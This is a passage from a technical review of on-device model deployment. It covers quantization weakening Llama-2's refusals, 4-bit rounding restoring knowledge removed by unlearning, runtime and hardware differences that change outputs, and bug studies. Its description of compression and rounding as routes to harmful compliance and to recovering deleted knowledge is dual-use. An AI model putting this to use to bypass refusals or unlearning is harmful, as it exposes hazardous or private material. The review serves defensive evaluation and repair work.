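Repairs for compressed weights either retrain the quantized model or leave its most important weights unrounded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did both. In the retraining version, the reference model and the quantized model answer the same prompts. Training then shifts the quantized model toward the reference model's answers and away from its own, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. It changes only the weights scored as important for safety and stores the changes at the same low precision as the other weights.

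The 16-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of the harmful requests in the test. A 4-bit version made with QLoRA answered 42.3% before the repair and 2.4% after it. Another 4-bit version, made with quantization-aware training, answered 16.9% before the repair and 1.6% after it.

Both of those compression methods train the model further, and Chen and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the training data. The 16.9% came from entirely harmless data. When they instead used ten examples that encouraged the model to comply, the figure rose to 82.9%. Some of the lost refusals therefore come from the extra training rather than from rounding. A company that uses quantization-aware training for an on-device model has to consider both effects.

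Choosing which weights to change mostly saved time. Changing all of them gave an answer rate of 1.6% and took 2.1 GPU-hours, while changing the top 60% gave 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU-hours. Changing only the top 20% gave 13.9%. Ordinary preference training without the selection step worked just as well on the QLoRA version but took about three times as long. The repair was less complete at lower precision, leaving answer rates of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

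For AWQ, which involves no further training, Chen and colleagues kept the important weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. They used a harder test here, which varies how randomly the model picks its words. In one setting, the 16-bit Llama answered 29.8% of harmful requests, the plain AWQ version 37.1% and the repaired version 30.6%. They also compared AWQ's worst result, 42.4%, with the 0.3% from the easier test, which greatly exaggerates the damage from AWQ.

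Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, refined the second approach. They scored each weight by its effect on safety and fairness minus its effect on general ability, and kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. They also tested languages other than English, where compression tended to do more harm. GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. For Qwen2.5 7B, the drops were 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1 points. A developer who tests refusal only in English could miss most of the loss.

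Their repair of the AWQ version of Llama gave these shares of safe replies:

| Language | 16-bit original | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The repaired model was far safer than the original by this measure, with four times as many safe replies in Korean. This is odd, because leaving some weights unrounded should only bring a model closer to its original behaviour. Perhaps rounding the remaining weights happened to push the model towards refusal, as it did with Kaya's Llama. If so, the model may also refuse more harmless requests. Al Hakim and colleagues found that its general usefulness was about the same, but they measured this with ordinary instructions, not with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

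The protection also takes a lot of memory, because it kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, an average of 11.2 bits per weight. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 11 GB instead of 4 GB, too much for nearly any phone. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce this to 6.4 GB. On one English test, that version still answered fewer harmful requests than the original (4.8% compared with 6.1%), but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

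### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Some developers go beyond refusal and try to remove knowledge from a model, such as private information, copyrighted text or instructions for causing harm. This is called *unlearning*. It usually means training the model a little further so that it can no longer produce the material, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible.

Quantization can partly undo unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after simple rounding to 4 bits. One method's models still lacked the knowledge at 4 bits, but only because unlearning had already made them useless for everything else.

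Compression can undo unlearning because rounding changes the weights more than unlearning does. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.09. Both values round to 0.1, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. If this happens to most weights, the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original model.

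*QUAIL* (2026) and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) both express this as a rule that rounding erases changes smaller than half a step and preserves larger ones. The rule is a useful rough guide but not strictly correct. With a step of 0.1, a change from 0.14 to 0.16 is only a fifth of a step, yet it moves the rounded weight from 0.1 to 0.2, while a change from 0.06 to 0.14 is most of a step and leaves the rounded weight at 0.1. If the original weights are spread evenly between the grid points, the share that end up with a new rounded value is the size of the change divided by the step. A change of 0.01 would then survive in about one weight in ten.

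Making larger changes would help, but it would also do more damage to the model's other abilities. The replies published in 2026 look for ways around this:

- *QUAIL* trains the model to keep a safety margin between its outputs before and after unlearning, so that the difference is large enough to survive rounding. It reports much less recovery at 4 bits and competitive performance on the knowledge that should remain.
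- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten the material, so that a small push from rounding does not bring it back. It reports that deliberately disturbing only about 0.1% of the weights during training was enough.

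The results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) only partly support its conclusion that forgetting survives 4-bit compression. On a set of books, scores for remembered material stayed the same or fell after compression. On a set of news articles, the score for word-for-word recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for factual knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8. These increases are much smaller than those in the 2024 experiments, but someone who had asked a developer to delete those facts might reasonably object to them.

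Each method's own developers ran these tests, mostly with one or two rounding schemes. The step size depends on the scheme, so unlearning that survives in one 4-bit file may fail in another made from the same model. A model developer who has promised to remove something needs to test for it in the file that goes onto the device.

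## Experiments that keep the weights and change the device or software

Compression changes a model's weights, but other experiments keep the weights fixed and change the camera that supplies the picture, the program that runs the model, or the chip that does the arithmetic. They show how much a model's behaviour can change on a device even when it has the same weights the developer tested.

### One image classifier and five phones

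In 2020, Cidon and colleagues fixed five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a monitor and used curtains to keep out other light. The monitor showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed them from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, then labelled all 68,125 photos using the same weights.

The classifier labeled 59 to 64% of each phone's photos correctly. But 14 to 17% of the images were unstable, meaning that the classifier labeled them correctly when one phone took the photo and incorrectly when another did.

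Some of this instability comes from ordinary camera noise. The Galaxy S10 took two photos moments apart, without anyone touching it. They looked identical, but the classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Instability was still much lower within a single phone than between phones, so noise cannot be the main explanation. The classifier had low confidence on most of the unstable photos, as with the answers that compression tends to change. In a noticeable number of cases, though, it was very confident about one phone's photo and unsure about another's.

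Cidon and colleagues then changed one step at a time:

| What they changed | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 3 | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | 4 | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing | 2 | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.11% |
| Phone processor and operating system, JPEG files | 5 | – | 0.64% |
| Phone processor and operating system, PNG files | 5 | – | 0% |

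Image processing mattered most. No phone gave full access to its image signal processor, so two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, converted the same raw photos instead. The accuracy and instability figures imply that the model got about 9.5% of the photos right only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. A photo editor is a rough substitute for a phone's own processing, so the combined 14% only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

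The rows don't add up to a total, and they aren't strictly comparable because they compare different numbers of versions. Adding a version can raise instability but never lower it, since each one adds another chance for disagreement. Image processing had the highest figure with only two versions, so its lead is probably larger than it looks.

For the last two rows, Cidon and colleagues sent identical picture files to five other phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but differed slightly from the Samsung, Google and Sony phones because of how the phones decoded JPEG files. With PNG files, which lose no information, all five phones gave the same answers. This result is reassuring about phone processors, but the experiment tested only one small classifier and did not specifically try to use the phones' NPUs.

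### Decoding, resizing and conversion

A JPEG file stores a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use a faster calculation that gives slightly different pixel values. The software then resizes the picture to fit the model's input, and resizing methods also differ. If two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 200 are merged into one, copying the nearest pixel gives 100 or 200, while averaging them gives 150.

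*SysNoise* (2023) measured what happens when these steps differ between training and deployment. It trained image classifiers with one decoder and one resizing method, then tested them with others. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by a tiny network for microcontrollers (MCUNet), a standard network (ResNet-50) and a newer, more accurate one (EfficientNet-B4):

| Change | MCUNet | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 |
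|---|---|---|---|
| Different decoder, average | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Different resizing, average | 4.02 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Different resizing, worst case | 9.31 | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| All tested changes together | 9.97 | 3.95 | 2.32 |

Using the wrong resizing method reduced MCUNet's accuracy more than two hundred times as much as 8-bit rounding did. A developer who checks the quantized model only on pictures prepared by the training software would miss nearly all of that loss. Within each family of networks, small models generally lost more accuracy than large ones, which is a problem for devices that can only run small models.

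The changes can also interact. Rounding ResNet-50 to 8 bits lowered its score by 0.06 points when it was the only change, but by a further 1.09 points when added to the other mismatches. Testing each step separately can therefore make the whole pipeline look safer than it is.

Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture, had different weak points. One detector lost 10.67 points of average precision, the usual score for this task, when *SysNoise* combined all the mismatches. The choice of decoder had almost no effect on it. Two small programming conventions had a much larger effect: whether a layer that shrinks the picture rounds its output size up or down, and whether the software adds 1 when it calculates the edges of a box. Either option works in both cases, but the device has to use the same one as in training.

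*SysNoise* imitated these mismatches with common software packages, mostly without using the devices. It reported the overall loss of accuracy but not how many answers changed.

Converting a model to another file format can be nearly harmless. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) trained five small networks in two frameworks, Keras and PyTorch, ten times each. It then converted them to ONNX, a widely used exchange format, and to Apple's Core ML. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.03 points. The ONNX versions assigned the same labels to the test data as the originals. So did most of the Core ML versions, but one image classifier changed 0.70% of its labels, although its accuracy only rose from 85.99% to 86.01%.

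The Core ML versions did much worse on pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the original model. One simple attack fooled two Keras classifiers on 46% and 43% of pictures before conversion, and on 90% and 89% after it. The same attack worked about equally well on the PyTorch classifiers before and after conversion. This suggests that the problem arises in the conversion from Keras to Core ML, although the study did not find the cause. All the converted models ran on a MacBook, so the results show the effects of the converter and its software without any effects of a phone's chip.

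### Runtimes for language models

A language model depends heavily on its runtime. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares five popular runtimes with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each model kept the same 16-bit weights, ran on the same NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU and always picked the most probable token.

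The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning. It solved 78.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Its final answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the problems. Gaps this large were unusual. On the same test, the scores of the three Qwen3 models each varied by less than 0.4 points across all the runtimes.

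Pape and colleagues traced much of the largest gaps to two default settings in Ollama. The first added a marker for the beginning of the text even when the prompt already had one. The second was a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This can make chat less repetitive, but a mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers. The table shows GSM8K scores with each default removed separately:

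| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 84.2% | 78.5% |
| Ollama with its defaults | 74.3% | 61.9% |
| Ollama without the extra marker | 82.6% | 69.2% |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | 76.0% | 73.5% |

For the DeepSeek model, the two corrections gain 7.4 and 11.7 points. Their sum is more than the whole gap, so the two problems must overlap. Both are easy to fix once a developer knows about them, and neither is related to the precision of the arithmetic.

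Numerical differences remained after these corrections. Many runtimes save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, which changes how they group the later additions and therefore how they round. Differences also arise when two tokens have the same 16-bit score, because the reference program always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while a runtime called LMDeploy could pick either.

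Removing one such difference at a time changed GSM8K scores by at most about 1 point. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, the largest change was 3.54 points in either direction, a net change of only seven answers. No numerical difference consistently made the models better or worse.

Tiny differences can matter because a long answer gives them many chances. Suppose that two runtimes, given the same text so far, choose different next tokens once in a thousand times. If these events are independent, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens comes out identical is:

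0.999^*n*

If two runtimes have a 0.1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, the chance that their outputs are identical is about 90% for a 100-token reply and less than 1% for 5,000 tokens of written-out reasoning. After the first difference, the runtimes continue different texts. One might set up an equation while the other tries out numbers, and a mistake in either attempt carries through to the end. Many pairs of replies still reach the same answer, so scores change much less than the text.

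Outputs often diverged early. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B's output in Ollama first differed from the reference text at around the 12th token. The DeepSeek model's replies were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference program.

The choice of runtime also affected safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, the prompts' success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between runtimes. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the prompts. Pape and colleagues investigated causes only for the mathematics and science tests, so the 8.9 points could come from default settings, numerical differences or both.

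These experiments used data-centre GPUs, so they don't measure how much a phone's chip changes a model's answers. A second GPU type, NVIDIA's L40, gave a similar spread of 17.2 points, which suggests that the software caused most of it. Problems with defaults could just as easily occur in a phone app, since any runtime has to assemble a prompt and choose tokens. The numerical results apply less well to phones, which would normally run a compressed model on a different kind of processor.

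A developer can at least record the runtime, its version and all its settings, and evaluate the model with the same setup the app will use. Published scores often come without these details. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that used locally run language models but released no code. Only 36% of those papers named the runtime.

### Phone processors

Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test on phones in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* They ran five language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on four recent Android phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips. They mainly studied speed and energy use, but also measured perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text.

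The first three columns of results below come from llama.cpp, which can run on all three of the phone's processors. It used 4-bit weights and kept activations in floating point. The last column gives the best NPU result with 16-bit integer activations, which required different software. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | CPU | GPU | NPU | NPU, integer activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.75 | 26.81 | 26.79 | 37.89 |
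| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.15 | 20.18 | 20.15 | 23.62 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.11 | 18.01 | 18.17 | 22.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.59 | 13.87 | over 1,000 | 16.27 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.42 | 11.42 | over 1,000 | 12.57 |

For the first three models, the choice of processor made almost no difference. The other two were useless on the NPU, although the same files worked on the CPU and GPU. Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp's NPU code was reading memory outside the area it should have used. Testing these files only on a phone's CPU would not have revealed the failure.

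Integer activations raised perplexity by 10 to 42% compared with the CPU. Some of that increase comes from the change of software. Within Qualcomm's program, GENIE, switching from floating-point to integer activations raised perplexity by 4.7% for the larger Llama model and 20.7% for the smaller one.

Even with 16 bits, one extreme value affects a whole block of activations, which can contain 262,144 numbers, because GENIE fixes the range in advance from calibration data and uses a single step size for the block. Developers still have a strong reason to use integer activations, which made the Llama models more than twice as fast and cut the energy per token by more than half.

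The software can change a model's results even when the processor and the number of bits stay the same. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit integer activations on the NPU, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 23.6 in GENIE and 43.5 in another program, MLLM. Describing the tested system as "the 4-bit model on a Snapdragon NPU" is therefore not precise enough, because it leaves out the software.

The processors could still give different answers even though their perplexities in the table are nearly equal. Cai and colleagues also report one perplexity for each combination of model, software and processor, rather than one for each phone. It is unclear how often the same language-model build would answer differently on the NPUs of different phones.

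*Quant-Trim in Practice* (Dhahri and Urban, 2025) provides some direct evidence for image models on other NPUs. Dhahri and Urban, who work at the optics company Zeiss, tested add-on NPUs from several manufacturers they did not name. Each manufacturer's compiler handles step sizes and clipping in its own way, which is often undocumented. A conventionally trained classifier scored 62.3% in the reference software, 64.3% on one NPU and 62.7% on another. A developer could not have predicted from the reference score that both devices would do better.

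### Data-centre chips and microcontrollers

A much larger comparison covers chips for data centres and desktop computers. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took about 4,000 real models apart and recombined the pieces into 100,000 artificial ones. They fed random inputs to each model on five chips and compared the outputs with those of an NVIDIA H200. For the 87,840 models that ran on every chip, the share with clearly different outputs was:

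| Chip | Models with different outputs |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% |

This comparison is mainly useful for showing where chips produce different results, not for estimating the failure rates an ordinary user should expect. The artificial models contain unusual combinations of operations, and random inputs produce more extreme values than real pictures or text would. The comparison also counted differences in the output numbers, which don't always change the model's answer.

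Some of the causes were plain faults. On the Mac, an operation that adds a border around data overwrote part of the data if the border was too large. Other causes involved calculations that have no proper result. Computers normally mark these results as "not a number" and carry the mark through later steps so that someone can notice the problem, but some common operations on the Mac turned the mark into zero without warning. Dividing a positive whole number by zero gave 4,294,967,295 on the NVIDIA chip, 0 on the Mac and the original number plus one on the AMD chip.

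Compilation also changed some models' outputs. Wen and colleagues reran the 77,291 models whose outputs had matched on all five chips, this time in PyTorch's two compiled modes, which are meant to be faster. On the Mac and Huawei chips, about 1.1% of the models gave different outputs from their uncompiled versions, and about 2% failed to compile in the newer mode. A developer who tests the uncompiled model can therefore miss a problem even when testing on the right chip.

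The tested version of a model may not run on a microcontroller at all. In *Bridging the Gap Between AI Quantization and Edge Deployment*, Köse, Ahmed and Jungeblut compared 32-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit and mixed versions of Tiny YOLOv2, a small object detector. They deployed the 8-bit version on a microcontroller, the STM32N6, because current tools support only 8 bits in practice. They propose keeping most of the model in 8 bits and using 4 bits for selected parts. Until tools support 4 bits in practice, a good 4-bit result in simulation is weak evidence of what such a device can do.

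### A tolerance of plus or minus one

Integer arithmetic gives repeatable answers only if the device performs the exact calculation. Android's Neural Networks API, an interface that let apps use a phone's GPU or NPU, did not require exact calculation. The blog post *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* explains that a chip maker's driver (the software that controls the chip) could pass Android's tests if each quantized multiplication was within 1 of the expected integer.

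Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the correct result is the integer 6, which stands for 0.6. An approved driver could return 5, 6 or 7, which stand for 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. An alarm set to sound above 0.65 could then stay silent on one approved phone and sound on another.

According to the post, Android relaxed its tests after objections from chip makers, whose hardware and drivers did not give exactly repeatable results. Some chips, for example, shift the range of values slightly so that zero falls exactly on the grid. The tolerance applied to each layer, so errors could build up through a network. For the image classifier MobileNet, the tests allowed a difference of 3. The post notes that such differences are usually harmless when classifying pictures, because the camera adds more variation. They matter more to anyone who needs to reproduce a decision exactly, such as an investigator working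 out why a self-driving car crashed.

Google deprecated the interface in Android 15, so the rule now matters mainly for older apps and devices.

### Training for device variation

If developers can't make every device behave the same way, they can try to train a model that is less sensitive to the differences. Cidon and colleagues adapted a method called *stability training*. During training, the model receives each photo together with a second version of it, and the program minimises:

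*L* = *L*₀ + α × *L*ₛ

Here *L*₀ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, *L*ₛ is a penalty for treating the two versions differently, and α sets how much the second penalty counts. They tried two forms of *L*ₛ, one comparing the model's internal features just before the final layer and the other comparing the probabilities it gives to the labels.

They trained the classifier on Samsung photos and measured the instability between Samsung and iPhone photos:

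| Second version of the photo | Comparing features | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photos per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Simulated phone differences | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduced instability by 75%, but the best result in the table is a 46% reduction, from 7.22% to 3.91%. The 75% figure probably compares 3.91% with the roughly 15% measured before any extra training. If so, much of the improvement came from ordinary training on photos of the same kind of scene, and the stability penalty roughly halved the remaining instability.

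Training with ten iPhone photos per class worked almost as well as training with a full set, so supporting a new phone need not take much data. Stability training also helped without any iPhone photos. Randomly changing the colours, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality of the training photos to simulate differences between phones reduced instability by about a third, from 6.62% to 4.52%. This result is more relevant to developers who can't know which phones people will buy. Stability training also slightly improved accuracy.

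Two simpler remedies helped less or had bigger drawbacks. Using raw photos and converting them all the same way reduced instability by 11.5%, but only two of the five phones could supply raw photos. Counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%. That may be fine for a search app that shows several results, but it doesn't work for an alarm.

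*SysNoise* tested several standard methods for making image models more robust. Training on artificially altered pictures helped with some mismatches and made others worse. Training on deliberate attacks made most mismatches worse, as did a method that adjusts the model while it is in use.

Picking a decoder or resizing method at random for each training step was more direct and worked better. A ResNet-50 trained with a single resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%, depending on the method used in the test. Mixed training raised the lowest score by 3.7 points, to 75.8%, and lowered the highest by 0.2 points, to 76.4%.

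Dhahri and Urban propose a training method, Quant-Trim, to address differences between NPU compilers. It gradually mixes rounded values into the model's calculations during training and regularly clips the largest weights, so that a few extreme values can't increase the step size. The same trained model then goes to every manufacturer's compiler. Compared with ordinary training, Quant-Trim reduced the average squared difference between the device's output scores and the reference scores by 66% on one NPU and 24% on another. On the first NPU, accuracy was 64.6%, the same as in the reference software. They did not report how many individual labels changed.

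## Bug records and developers' accounts

Bug reports describe failures that developers ran into on their own projects, whereas the experiments so far tested for failures that researchers chose to look for. The reports show where deployment tends to go wrong, but include only the problems that somebody noticed and reported.

### Faults in mobile apps

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, collected 304 faults from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers share code and report problems with it. All of them arose while developers were putting trained models onto phones with TensorFlow Lite (since renamed LiteRT) or Apple's Core ML. Nearly half arose during conversion:

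| Stage | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the model | 147 | 48.4% |
| Building it into the app | 38 | 12.5% |
| Preparing the input data | 7 | 2.3% |
| Running the model | 110 | 36.2% |
| Retraining it on the phone | 2 | 0.7% |

The most common conversion fault, with 46 cases, was an operation that the phone's format did not support. This fault is easy to notice because the converter stops, but fixing it can cause a less obvious problem. Developers resolved 34 of the 304 faults by changing the original model, for example by replacing or deleting an unsupported operation. The earlier evaluation then no longer applies to the model in the app.

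About a fifth of the faults (20.1%) caused no crash or error message. Some of these faults only slowed the app, but in 39 cases the app ran and gave unexpected results. Developers fixed nearly half of the 39 by correcting the code that prepares the model's input or interprets its output. Training software often prepares the input in a separate step, which the developer then has to write again for the app. If a model was trained on brightness values between 0 and 1 but the app supplies values between 0 and 255, the model will still produce an answer, and no error message will warn the developer that the answer is meaningless.

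### A crash and a silent wrong answer

Two bugs from this collection show the difference. One developer had trained a classifier with a single output, the probability that the label was 1. When converting it to Core ML, the developer listed two labels, 0 and 1. The converter required one output per label, so it stopped with an error. The developer fixed this by adding a second output to the model.

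Another developer had a much harder time:

1. The developer converted a model from Keras, a training framework, to TensorFlow Lite, and quantized it in the process.
2. The converted model ran without an error message.
3. Its predictions were worse than the original model's.
4. Quantization normally changes some predictions, so the developer could not tell whether the rounding or a bug was responsible.
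5. The cause turned out to be a faulty conversion function in version 1.10 of TensorFlow. Upgrading to version 1.11 fixed it.

A developer in this position can convert the model again without quantization. If the predictions are still worse, rounding cannot be the whole explanation. If they recover, the cause could be the rounding itself or a bug in the code that does it. Careful 8-bit rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so a large drop is a reason to look for a bug.

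### Defects in converters

Chen and colleagues left out GitHub issues labelled as framework bugs, so their collection mostly concerns how developers used the tools. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024) studied defects in the tools in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*. They analysed 200 resolved GitHub issues, half from the converter that turns PyTorch models into the ONNX exchange format and half from the one for TensorFlow models.

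A converter loads the model as a graph of connected operations, replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent, simplifies the graph, writes the file and checks it. The replacement step accounted for 148 of the 200 defects (74%). Replacements are not always one-to-one. For example, one PyTorch operation finds both the largest value in each row and its position, which takes two operations in ONNX.

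The converter crashed in 112 cases (56%). In 65 cases (33%), it produced a valid model file that computed the wrong results. Problems with operators or data types caused 30 of these 65 cases, and errors in the converter's algorithms, such as a faulty simplification of the graph, caused another 13.

Jajal and colleagues also ran the converters on real models from Hugging Face, a public model library, and compared the outputs before and after conversion. Only 20 of 1,605 models (about 1%) gave different outputs, so the share of conversions that go wrong appears to be far below a third. Even 1% may overstate the problem, because the researchers counted any difference above 0.0000001, which is often too small to change an answer.

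Unusual, randomly generated models did much worse. Of the 1,244 that converted and ran, 320 (26%) gave different outputs. No single operation explained the errors, but 312 of the 320 models contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in the correctly converted models. The converters' test suites included very few of the sequences found in the faulty models. Developers therefore have more reason to compare outputs when they design a new architecture than when they use a popular model.

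Successfully converting one version of a model also doesn't guarantee that another version will convert. Among differently trained versions of T5, a language model, 183 TensorFlow conversions succeeded and 121 failed, and Jajal and colleagues could not find out why.

### Bugs in language-model runtimes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs in five runtimes for language models. A few had more than one symptom:

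| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A particular feature fails | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 6% |
| The program hangs | 35 | 4% |
| Silent internal error | 12 | 1% |

Programming errors, such as faulty algorithms, accounted for 41% of the causes and led to most of the unexpected outputs. Another 29% were problems with the environment, such as an incompatible processor or software version, and 23% were problems with settings. The rest involved input and output or managing memory and other resources.

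Eight of the silent errors occurred during conversion, when the tool wrote a faulty model file without a warning. In one case, llama.cpp's converter took a broken model file and produced a new one that appeared complete.

The 13% for unexpected output is probably too low. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 102 bugs that affected the generated text:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
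| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different text under different settings or on different systems, with randomness off | 17 |
| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

Anyone reading the reply would notice 85 of these. The other 17 were found only because someone compared two outputs that should have matched. A user who gets a fluent reply with a wrong number in it has little reason to suspect the runtime. In tests by Pape and colleagues, for example, Ollama's repetition penalty caused wrong solutions, many of which may have looked like ordinary mistakes.

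Of the 929 bugs, 411 came from vLLM and DeepSpeed, which are for cloud servers rather than devices, and 338 came from llama.cpp and MLC-LLM, which also support phones. The mix of symptoms was nearly the same in all five runtimes, but the components with the most bugs differed. In llama.cpp and MLC-LLM, these were the conversion tools, which had 18% of llama.cpp's bugs and 28% of MLC-LLM's.

Another 16% of llama.cpp's bugs were in its basic operations, which its developers write by hand for each kind of processor. The memory fault that ruined two models on phone NPUs in Cai and colleagues' tests was this kind of problem. Liu and colleagues stopped collecting bugs in December 2024, so their data doesn't cover newer NPU code.

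All three collections are also skewed towards bugs that somebody could explain. Chen and colleagues required an accepted answer on Stack Overflow or a closed issue on GitHub, Jajal and colleagues looked for issues with a recorded fix, and Liu and colleagues excluded open issues. A fault that appears on one phone model and that nobody can reproduce is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

### A small language model in an Android game

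A model can run as intended and still be too weak for its job. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes putting small language models into Palabrita, an Android game in which players guess a hidden word. The project's public history contains 204 commits (saved sets of changes) from five days in April 2026, about 90 of them related to AI.

At first, the model had to invent a whole puzzle: a word, its category, its difficulty and five hints, all in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Players with enough memory on their phones could use Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters, and others could use Qwen3 0.6B, with about 600 million. These were the main problems:

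| Problem | How often | Oliveira's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Word has the wrong number of letters | 30–50% of early attempts, 10–15% after better prompts | Take words from a prepared list |
| Extra formatting around the JSON | Most early replies, 20–30% after better prompts | Remove it automatically |
| Replies become repetitive | After about 3 puzzles with Qwen, 5 to 7 with Gemma | Start a new session every 5 puzzles |
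| Long wait | 1 to 3 minutes for 7 puzzles | Ask only for hints, which takes 1 to 2 seconds per puzzle |

Qwen also tended to translate the JSON's field names into the player's language, so the app could not find the fields. Oliveira wrote code that recognised each field by its type instead of its name.

Asking the model for fewer fields made a usable reply more likely. If each field has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, seven fields will all be right 32% of the time (0.85^7) and two fields 72% of the time (0.85^2). By the fifth day, the model only had to write three hints for a given word. If it failed, the app showed generic hints.

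Some of the problems came from habits formed with cloud models. Oliveira had carried over an instruction from a design for cloud models, so an early prompt told the model to reply using "the provided function", which the app did not have. Oliveira also spent most of a day on seven bugs unrelated to the model's answers. They were in the way the app used Android's scheduler for background tasks, and Oliveira eventually removed the scheduler.

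If the model returns a seven-letter word instead of a five-letter one, nothing crashes, because the runtime treats it as a normal reply. The app could catch this mistake by counting letters. It is much harder to check automatically whether a hint is accurate, and the app still uses the model to write hints. That is tolerable in a word game, where a bad hint wastes a guess.

The frequencies are one developer's estimates, and the speed measurements come from a single phone, a Pixel 7 Pro. Oliveira did not compare the models with uncompressed versions, so the case cannot show that compression or the phone caused the errors. A model with 600 million parameters may count letters just as badly in a data centre. Running the same prompts on the 16-bit version on a server would have helped to identify the cause.

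### What developers say they do

Surveys can reach developers who never file a bug report. Jajal and colleagues also surveyed 92 engineers, but only 14 deployed models to mobile devices and 14 to embedded or other connected devices. Of the 32 who had run into problems with ONNX, 19 mentioned crashes and 19 mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models. In the GitHub issues, by contrast, crashes were nearly twice as common as wrong models. The difference may mean that developers are more likely to report crashes than worse results, although "performance" could include speed as well as accuracy. Only 16 engineers described how they dealt with problems, and five of them said they tested the converted model by running it.

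In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Edge platforms, such as mobile devices, made up 6% of the deployment environments respondents named, and the paper does not report results for them separately. Overall, 77% said they monitored their models in use, some by hand (19% of all respondents) or through users' feedback (9%).

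About three quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in use, compared with about half of those who did not. People may start monitoring because they have had problems, but some of the others probably had problems they did not know about. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use were not monitored at all. Naveed and colleagues recruited many of their own participants through LinkedIn messages, and people interested in monitoring may have been more likely to reply.

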